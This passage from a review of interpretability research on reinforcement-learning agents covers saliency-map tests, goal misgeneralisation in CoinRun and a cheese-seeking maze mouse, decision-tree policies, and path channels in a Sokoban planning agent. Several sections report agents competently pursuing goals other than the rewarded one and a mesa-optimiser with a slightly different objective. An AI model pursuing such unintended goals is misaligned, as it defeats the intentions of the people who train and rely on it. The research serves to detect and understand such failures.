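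| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 20 |
| 300 | 67 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 84 |

All the agents completed over 99% of the levels they had trained on, so the memorisation shows up only on unseen levels. The trend is strong, but the ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess the number of training levels from how smooth the value function was, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

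The scoring is a bigger problem. A feature scored well only if it responded consistently to the same objects and its effect on the value made sense. Background objects weren't supposed to matter, so a feature that reliably detects a particular cloud near the end of a memorised level could be easy to understand and still get a low score. Part of the trend may therefore come from varied training making agents use sensible cues, rather than making their features easier to read.

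The researchers also tried to draw each feature's ideal input by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to activate the feature. This gave only clouds of colour for every layer except the first, even after they trained an agent on randomly drawn characters and objects. This result complicates the hypothesis. They called it "highly unproven", and it still has little direct support beyond this one game.

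Later work on the same game shows how badly features can fail outside the training data. For a case study in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward. The networks had low error on ordinary test data but didn't adequately represent the relevant objects. One network predicted a reward of 9.8 for an edited scene with the character and coin moved to the left. After 128 steps of adjusting the pixels to raise the prediction, the scene was almost entirely random-looking dots and the predicted reward was 1,217. The tools exposed the failure but didn't reveal what the networks were computing.

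### Turning maps into predictions

Most researchers who used saliency maps never tested the explanations they drew from them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered a reason for the agent's behavior, but only three came with a further experiment. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

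Atrey and colleagues suggested putting every claim based on a saliency map in a standard form: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which produces this behaviour. They tested three claims by changing the state of the game, using versions of Atari games that let a researcher place each object. Moving an object and redrawing the screen avoids the distortions from blurring pixels, which can create screens the game would never show.

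The claim about Breakout was that agents learn to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright patch on the map with it. Instead, the patch faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the patch. So the original brightness depended on where the tunnel was, not just on there being one. The agent might still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them. The experiment compared maps, not the agent's shots, so it didn't directly test whether the agent aims.

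In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. The researchers suspected the agent was using the score to keep track of its route. To test this, they froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, set it to random numbers or kept resetting it to zero. The agent collected less reward, often because it died early, and the random and reset scores did the most harm. The score did matter, as the maps suggested, but the maps looked almost the same whichever change the researchers made. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.274 for the main type of map, so nobody could have used the maps to predict which change would hurt the agent.

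The claim that enemies become more salient as they approach the player failed most clearly, though it had looked true to people watching the game. In perturbation maps of ordinary play, an enemy's distance from the player correlated weakly with its saliency (−0.19 to −0.32). When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the correlations ranged only from −0.13 to 0.13.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. This has become standard advice. A later overview, *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also recommends using attribution to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them.

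### Different maps of the same decision

A map can also be wrong about which pixels matter. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on four games. One check replaced the agent's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer. A good map should change completely, but maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' formula changed little when only the output layer was random, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the decision. Measuring the change in only the chosen action's output, instead of in every action's output, largely fixed this.

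The formula can also mix information about how well the game is going with information about which move is best. In the earlier example, blurring the ball changed the logits from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0), which made "down" the likeliest action, and the score was 2.5. Suppose that blurring the points display changes them from (3, 1, 0) to (5, 3, 2). The score is ½(4 + 4 + 4) = 6, but softmax gives the same probabilities as it did without the blur, because every logit rose by 2. The map would be brightest at the points display, even though blurring it has no effect on the action.

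Huber and colleagues found that SARFA, which compares the probabilities after softmax, was best at finding what affects the choice of action, but covering patches of the input was better at finding what affects the value. SARFA didn't highlight the points display in any of the maps they inspected, while the other methods regularly did.

Their other test started from a fully hidden screen and uncovered the pixels in order of supposed importance, to measure how quickly the agent's original output returned. No method did well consistently. The results depended on whether the researchers hid pixels with black or with random colours. With random colours, randomly drawn maps beat all five methods in two of the games at finding what affects the action. So two careful researchers could get different maps of the same decision, and each map could be accurate for a different question.

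### Where attribution stops

Even an accurate map can mislead about the reason for an action. Deep agents for Pong can produce maps that highlight the ball and both paddles, which is what a sensible player would watch. But when Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, hid the opponent's paddle, the agent couldn't catch the ball. The computer opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball, and the agent had learned to rely on it. The map correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle but didn't show that the agent was using it to locate the ball. Greydanus and colleagues had suspected their agent of a similar over-reliance on a predictable opponent, although the details differ.

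Such shortcuts are common. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made games easier, for instance by stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross. Human players improved on 13 of 15 altered games, but the most robust standard agent lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. The CoinRun agent has a similar weakness. Credit was assigned to the coin in its attribution maps, but the agent usually ran past the coin when other researchers moved it.

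Changing the game can show that an agent depends on something it shouldn't, but only if someone thinks of the right change. Researchers have also replaced matrix factorisation with sparse autoencoders as a way to find features inside agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a term to the usual loss, so that the active features $z$ must also predict the agent's action logits $\ell$:

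$$\alpha\,\lVert G(z) - \ell\rVert^2,$$

where $G$ is a linear map and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the term. This discourages the autoencoder from discarding whatever affects the action, much as Hilton and colleagues factorised attributions instead of plain activations. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies sparse features to robots.

The main limitation of attribution, even with better features, is that it can show that a paddle, a coin or a feature affects a decision, but not how the agent uses it. An agent could use the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is, to choose where to aim, or both, and the attribution map could highlight the same pixels in each case. To tell these uses apart, researchers have to follow the information through the later layers and intervene on it there.

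## Can an agent's goal be found inside its network?

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin still jumped over lava and dodged enemies on its way to the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, where an agent in a new environment stays competent but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Falling into the lava would be a more ordinary failure of skill, and an agent that fails that way can usually do less harm than a competent agent with the wrong goal.

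The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, until Langosco and colleagues moved it after training. Going to the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward during training, so the agent couldn't learn from the rewards to prefer one over the other.

Success rates can hide a wrong goal, because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

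Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the last 20% of each training level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere.

Other agents picked up other wrong goals. One learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another was rewarded only for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

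Even in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues needed a further experiment to tell whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply going right. They made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall. So the actor and the critic had learned different goals, and neither had learned to value the coin.

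### A choice between the cheese and the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent is a mouse that gets a reward for reaching cheese. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It was trained on 100,000 random mazes in which the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and occasionally to neither.

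To find out whether this choice is predictable, Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. They then fitted a logistic regression to three distances:

- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps through the maze;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line.

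The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. The regression predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances eliminated a little over a third of the errors.

The straight-line distance to the cheese is a surprising predictor. If the mouse's only goal were to reach the cheese quickly, its behavior should depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not the distance through the walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the approach. The evidence for this is fairly weak, though. Leaving out straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and across 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, its estimated effect was zero in three and reversed in one.

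### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and looked at how the channels changed. In 11 of them, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese.

They tested these channels by patching in activations from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make it act as if the cheese were there.

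| Channels replaced | What changed | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | Likeliest action at the decision square (200 mazes) | 11% of cases | 40% of cases |
| 11 cheese channels | Action probabilities, averaged over all squares (30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | Action probabilities, averaged over all squares (30 mazes) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

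At decision squares, the cheese's location clearly matters. The average over all squares is weaker evidence of this, since about 70% of the effect remained when the cheese stayed in the same place. The choice of action may not depend much on the cheese at most squares, which would shrink the average difference. But the channels evidently carry other information too, and Mini and colleagues suspect they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions.

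They also tried to redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often walked towards that square and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route between the mouse's starting corner and the top-right corner.

To measure this, they took the probability $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ of each correct action on the shortest path to the target and calculated the geometric mean over the path's $t$ steps:

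$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

If the probabilities on a four-step path are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their product is about 0.073 and the score is 0.52. The score makes long and short paths comparable, but it is much higher than the 7% chance of walking the path without a mistake. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the edit to channel 55 scored 0.647 on average, and editing all 11 channels scored 0.695. On a ten-step path, a mouse with a 0.695 probability of taking the right step each time would go directly to the target only about 3% of the time.

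Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The network must therefore also use the cheese's location in ways that the 11 channels don't capture.

### A policy written as rules

A wrong goal would be easier to find if the policy were a short list of rules. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) used a method called SYMPOL to train policies of this kind, in the form of *decision trees*. Each branching point in a tree is a yes-or-no question about one input, such as whether there is lava directly ahead, and the answers lead to an action.

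Ordinary gradient training doesn't work on a decision tree's yes-or-no questions, because a tiny change to a threshold usually doesn't change the answer. SYMPOL rounds each answer to yes or no when the agent acts, but ignores the rounding when calculating gradients. The more common approach is to train a neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it. The tree can behave quite differently from the network, so its rules may not explain the network's policy.

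Marton and colleagues tested SYMPOL on DistShift, a small grid where the agent has to get past lava to reach a goal square. The lava and the goal were always in the same places, and the agent solved the task every time. But the rules in its decision tree only made it keep an empty square on its left, which in this layout meant following the wall, and avoid stepping into lava. The researchers could tell from these rules that the agent hadn't learned to look for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. After they retrained it on random layouts, the new tree had rules for recognising the goal and walking to it.

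Neural networks failed in the same way on the altered grids, but nobody could have read this from their weights. The trees were also small, averaging about 50 nodes in the control tasks.

The main drawback of trees is their poor performance on some tasks. SYMPOL matched a neural network at balancing a pole on a cart, but scored −57 against the network's 241 at landing a spacecraft. A tree considers one input at a time, which suits grids of objects better than physical control, where the right action depends on several quantities together. Marton (2026) adds in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, that trees struggle with images and become harder to train as the number of inputs and the depth grow. Training is also unstable, because changing the question at the top can send every situation down a different branch.

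The DistShift tree is readable partly because its inputs are already meaningful. Each one identifies the object on a nearby square. The maze agent's input is a 64 × 64 colour image, or 12,288 numbers. A rule about the redness of one pixel would be easy to read but would explain very little.

### Predicting goals from the training sequence

We can also predict what an agent will pursue from how it was trained, without looking inside its network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to pursue one object, such as a red cross. The other 96 then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested each agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and counted how often it went to each object.

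The agents' choices between two rewarding objects were mostly consistent, although they had never had to make such a choice before. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting, not counting near-ties.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the preference for that feature and taught the agent less about the new one.

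Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model called *latent policy gradients*. In its simplest version, each feature has a weight, and an object's value $v$ is the sum of its features' weights. An agent that can go for the object or do nothing chooses the object with probability

$$\frac{e^v}{1+e^v}.$$

Training on an object raises or lowers the weights of its features until the object reaches a target value.

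Suppose the target is 2 and all weights start at 0. Training on a red diamond gives "red" and "diamond" a weight of 1 each. A red cross is then worth 1, so training on it next adds only 1 more, half to "red" and half to "cross".

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent keeps its preference for diamonds, comes to prefer red more strongly, and learns to value crosses only half as much as it otherwise would. In the full model, the agent can also learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another.

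Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The model used 57 parameters in total and predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when only episodes that ended at one of the two objects counted. Both percentages come from the data used for fitting, but the model's error rose by only about 1% on training sequences left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than chance.

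The order of the stages mattered little. A version of the model that used both goals but ignored their order did nearly as well, while one that used only the last goal did much worse. All the agents used the same type of network and the same training algorithm, with one random seed each. The researchers also varied only a few features of the mazes, which they had chosen themselves, so it is not clear how well the model would work for agents with less obvious goals.

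### Does the mouse want the cheese?

The experiments by Mini and colleagues support the claim that their 11 channels carry the cheese's location and that later layers use it to choose actions. The paper makes a stronger claim when it describes the channels as part of circuits for the goal of reaching the cheese. A mouse trained to *avoid* cheese would also have to track its location. The channels may therefore represent something like a belief about where the cheese is, and any desire for it would depend on how later layers use that belief.

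A steering experiment supports the same conclusion. Mini and colleagues subtracted the network's activations on a maze without cheese from those on the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this "cheese vector" from the activations while the mouse ran often made it ignore the cheese. Adding the vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, though it might have if the vector represented the strength of a desire. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. The vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These results suggest that the vector mostly represents the presence of cheese at a particular location.

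There is still a good case for talking about goals. The mazes are random, so the mouse can't reach the cheese by repeating memorised moves. It finds routes through mazes it has never seen, and changing one activation can redirect the whole route. Brown and Young's agents also had fairly consistent preferences among objects, including some with colours and shapes absent from their training.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of states and actions the agent went through. One calculation averages the probability of $\tau$ over possible reward functions $R$ that an agent might be pursuing, and another averages it over possible fixed policies $d$:

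$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ gives the prior probability of each reward function or policy. If the first number is larger, pursuing some goal is the better explanation. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's *old* location was goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point, the probability was only 0.067.

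The evidence for habits comes from later layers of the maze network. A student on the ARENA course examined the last convolutional layer in a forum post, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, and found channels that seem to mean "go up" or "go right". In mazes like those in training, when channel 121 had high activations, the way to the cheese was almost always up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time that the channel's activations were high, and usually missed the cheese.

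The student then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. The post suggests that many such components each push the mouse in a direction and the final layers add up the pushes. In that case, the mouse could behave as if it were choosing between two goals without any part of the network comparing them. The DistShift agent is a simpler example. It reached the goal every time in training, though its rules only made it follow a wall.

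Both descriptions can be true, since adding up pushes could be the mechanism through which a goal works. They differ when they predict different behaviour. If the mouse wanted only the cheese, the cheese's distance from the corner shouldn't matter, yet this was the most useful of the three distances for predicting the mouse's choice. With only fixed habits, the mouse should cope badly with new routes, but it often copes well. The evidence best fits a mouse that can navigate flexibly to cheese but does so only under certain conditions, which depend on where the cheese was in training. Calling this a "context-dependent goal" is reasonable if the term doesn't imply that the mouse will seek cheese everywhere.

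### Goals nobody has thought to look for

In all of these studies of networks, the researchers already had a good idea of what the agent might be pursuing. Mini and colleagues knew to look for the cheese and the corner because the two had appeared together in training. They could move the cheese and watch the channels, but the corner never moves, so the same method couldn't have revealed it. They made a separate steering vector for the corner by opening a path to a higher point in the maze, but that also required knowing what to look for.

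The formal test has the same limitation. It can find which reward function best explains an agent's behaviour, but only among those the researchers include. On the small grid, they could include one for every square the agent could reach. In a larger environment, such a list would be far too long to evaluate and might still omit some goals.

Sparse autoencoders could suggest features that might represent the goal, but a maze agent also has to represent walls, openings and its own position, and it doesn't pursue most of what it represents. Researchers would have to edit each feature and observe where the agent goes, in environments where the intended goal and the unknown one lead to different places. Such environments are hard to design without knowing both goals. Random layouts can separate the two by chance, as the randomly placed coins did in CoinRun, but only if they vary something that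 distinguishes the goals.

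## Can an agent plan without being given a model of its world?

An agent can pursue a goal without planning how to reach it. The mouse in the maze, for example, may never work out a route. Planning means working out future actions before taking the first. Agents that plan usually use a model of the environment that engineers gave them or built them to learn. Nanda's 2023 list of open questions included whether model-free agents reason about their future actions. Researchers have since answered this in some detail, mostly for one type of agent playing one game.

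### An agent that does better with time to think

Sokoban is a puzzle played on a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square ahead unless a wall or another box is in the way. To solve a level, the player has to get every box onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push can make a level unsolvable, for instance by trapping a box in a corner that isn't a target.

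In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which became very good at this game. Its convolutional network is also recurrent, meaning that it keeps a memory from one move to the next. The most studied version has three layers, each with a memory of 32 channels that have the same layout as the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move, which lets it keep computing while the board stays the same.

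The agent does better with more passes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) cites a 4.7% improvement in the share of levels solved when the network receives the first board ten times before it has to move. It also cites an earlier finding that the agent often pauses for a few steps on its own. Extra time would help a planner, but it might also help a network that needs several passes to combine many heuristics.

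### What counts as planning?

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence what the agent does.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have often said that an agent plans only if it chooses its actions by consulting an explicit world model. The standard example is MuZero, a program that learns a model of its game and searches through possible continuations before each move. Anyone can check whether an agent meets this definition by looking at how engineers built it. But the definition also means that a model-free agent can't plan, whatever its network has learned to do. Bush and colleagues use a looser definition, close to those of neuroscientists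 and classical AI researchers, which requires only that the agent somehow predict the consequences of its actions.

The evaluation condition is the hardest to test. Nobody showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku met it when choosing rhymes in advance. The evidence that the Sokoban agent met it was also weaker at first than the evidence for the other conditions.

### Reading the plan off the board

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent that solved 97.3% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. They guessed that it would store its plan square by square. For each square, they trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were the four directions and "never". The labels came from what the agent later did in 3,000 levels.

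The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored at the square in question. With five possible answers, such a probe has 32 × 5 = 160 parameters, so it can learn little of the game by itself.

The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, averaged over the five answers. It is high for an answer only if the probe finds most of the squares with that answer and is usually right when it predicts it. The probes for box pushes scored between 0.87 and 0.93, depending on the layer, while a baseline probe on the same square of the raw board scored 0.25.

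That baseline is weak because a single square of the board shows almost nothing about where a box will go. When both kinds of probe could also use the eight neighbouring squares, the baseline rose to 0.52 and the probes on the agent's memory reached about 0.94. A good Sokoban player could work out the pushes from the whole board, but the probes show that the agent has already done much of this work and stored the result at the relevant square.

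The agent could instead have stored its plan as an ordered list of moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. These probes used a layer's entire memory and had 10,240 parameters, but they beat their baseline only by a small margin. So the plan seems to be more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves.

When drawn on the board, the arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the paths grow over successive passes, forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several growing at once. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what it would later do.

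Some examples also look like evaluation. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have gotten behind it for the next push. Within a few passes, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues also added walls in the middle of some levels, and the arrows moved to a route that was still open. They designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that such revisions happen but not how often.

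### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box along either a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

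| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors (%) | Agent's route: random vectors (%) | Box's route: probe vectors (%) | Box's route: random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors of similar length worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's route. Perhaps almost any large disturbance on the short route can sometimes stop the agent from taking it. The comparison is therefore most convincing for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked, and least convincing for those in the first layer.

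The same kind of edit could also improve the agent's play. In another set of 200 levels, a box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking time, but it solved the vast majority after some steps of it. Adding a probe vector at one or two squares let the agent solve some of them without thinking time. This would be hard to explain if the arrows were only a by-product of the agent's decisions.

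### The channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues investigated how the network produces these arrows. They studied a DRC agent from their earlier work, which had the same three layers and three passes but had trained for longer. They examined all 96 channels in its memory and could read the plan from individual channels, without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right.

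Taufeeque and colleagues call these *path channels*. Of the 96 channels, 20 track the boxes' future moves, 10 track the agent's, and 29 combine several directions, for a total of 59 path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark the positions of objects, mainly targets, and another eight pick out the agent's next move and pass it to the output. The remaining 21 have no label because the researchers couldn't find a clear pattern in them.

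To test the labels, the researchers set the stored values of some channels to zero before each step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The channels still worked but couldn't carry anything over from earlier steps. Clearing all 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the 37 others cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also cleared 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels hold most of the long-term information, though the others matter too.

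Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. The agent needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is done, and then the activation moves to a short-term channel.

Editing the path channels also gave better control than editing along probe directions. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different next move in 10,000 situations. They succeeded in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and in 82.5% with a probe for box moves. The figures for the agent's own moves were 53.2% and 20.7%. The agent's channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, which lowers both numbers. They conclude that the probes partly relied on channels that only correlate with the plan, a common problem with probes.

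### A corridor of five squares

The network builds its paths with *kernels*, the small filters of a convolutional layer, which compute each square's new value from the old values around it. For example, a corridor of five squares might have the agent on square 1, a box on square 2 and the target on square 5. The agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3 and 4, so in the finished plan the box-right channel should be 1 on those squares and 0 on the other two.

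Kernels that respond to the picture of the board start the plan at both ends. They activate square 2, because there is a box on it, and square 4, because a push to the right from there would put the box on the target. The channel now contains

$$(0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0).$$

Two further kernels extend the path. The forward kernel adds to each square the value of the square on its left, so it carries the path onward from the box. The backward kernel adds the value of the square on the right, which carries the path back from the target. In a simplified version with all weights equal to 1, the new value of square $i$ is

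$$p_i' = p_i + p_{i-1} + p_{i+1},$$

with anything above 1 cut to 1 and anything below −1 raised to −1. Square 3 gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which becomes 1, so the two halves of the path have met. Squares 1 and 5 would get a 1 as well, but the network adds negative values where a path should end. With −1 added on each of these squares, the result is

$$(0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0),$$

which is the right plan, and further passes leave it unchanged.

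Now replace the target on square 5 with a wall. Suppose the path has already grown from the box as far as square 4, and the wall has a value of −1. The backward kernel carries negative values along the path just as it carries positive ones. Using only that kernel, to keep the arithmetic short, the values change like this:

| Passes | Square 2 (box) | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
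| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The dead-end route disappears from its far end first, leaving the box free to take another. With both kernels running, the wall's negative value must outweigh the positive values arriving from the box.

In the real network, other kernels let a path turn a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from box-down to box-right. These kernels are weaker than the ones that extend a path straight ahead, so a path turns mostly when it can't continue in the same direction. If a box has two possible routes, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

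### Tests of the mechanism

In one large level, the path growing backward from the target went straight at a junction and ended at a wall. Negative values then travelled back to the junction and weakened that route, and a path in the other direction took over and reached the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network never found the correct route, and its plan ran through the wall.

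They repeated this edit across 512 levels, wherever part of a plan faded sharply next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, probably in part because short-term channels also use negative values for the competition between directions. These results are better evidence for evaluation than the examples from Bush and colleagues because they show what makes the network drop a plan. But they mainly concern paths that run into walls, and it is less clear how the network detects that a box would block the agent's own way.

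The mechanism also predicts that the network can mistakenly choose a longer route, because the path channels don't measure length. The network normally chooses shorter routes because their two halves meet sooner. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly completed routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one was missing two, it chose the short one.

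Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this makes the agent a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and that its objective differs slightly from the one in training. The training reward included a small penalty for every step, but the values in the path channels don't reflect a path's length. The agent does search, and the experiment shows that the two objectives can favour different routes. But the researchers needed an artificial starting state to show this. In ordinary play, the agent prefers whichever route connects first, which is usually the shortest.

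Knowing the mechanism also helped explain why the agent failed on boards much larger than those in training. Activations faded after 10 to 15 squares, so long paths never joined up. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the plan by a constant kept the activations from fading too soon and let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level. Taufeeque and colleagues give the constant as 1.4 in their main text but as 1.2 in their detailed account, where 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop. The repair is therefore sensitive to the constant, and it fails on still larger levels.

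The same structures appeared in four more networks that the team trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method found 21 to 28 box channels in each, along with both kinds of extension kernel, and most of the networks showed the same pattern of competition between directions. In the main network, that pattern was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Bush and colleagues found that their agent began to benefit from thinking time early in training, around when their probes began to work well.

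This is one of the most complete explanations of a network that does something this complicated, but it has gaps besides the 21 unlabelled channels. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, and nobody knows how the network decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle slightly can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

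The extension kernels encode the fact that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative values at walls encode the fact that a box can't move into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the kernels as part of a learned model of the environment, or *transition model*. The agent seems to have learned some of what an explicit world model would contain, though someone who requires such a model could object that nobody built this one as a separate component.

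Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any sufficiently general agent must have learned a model of its world, however it was built or trained. Their theorem applies to agents that take a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the whole state, and that every state can be reached from every other.

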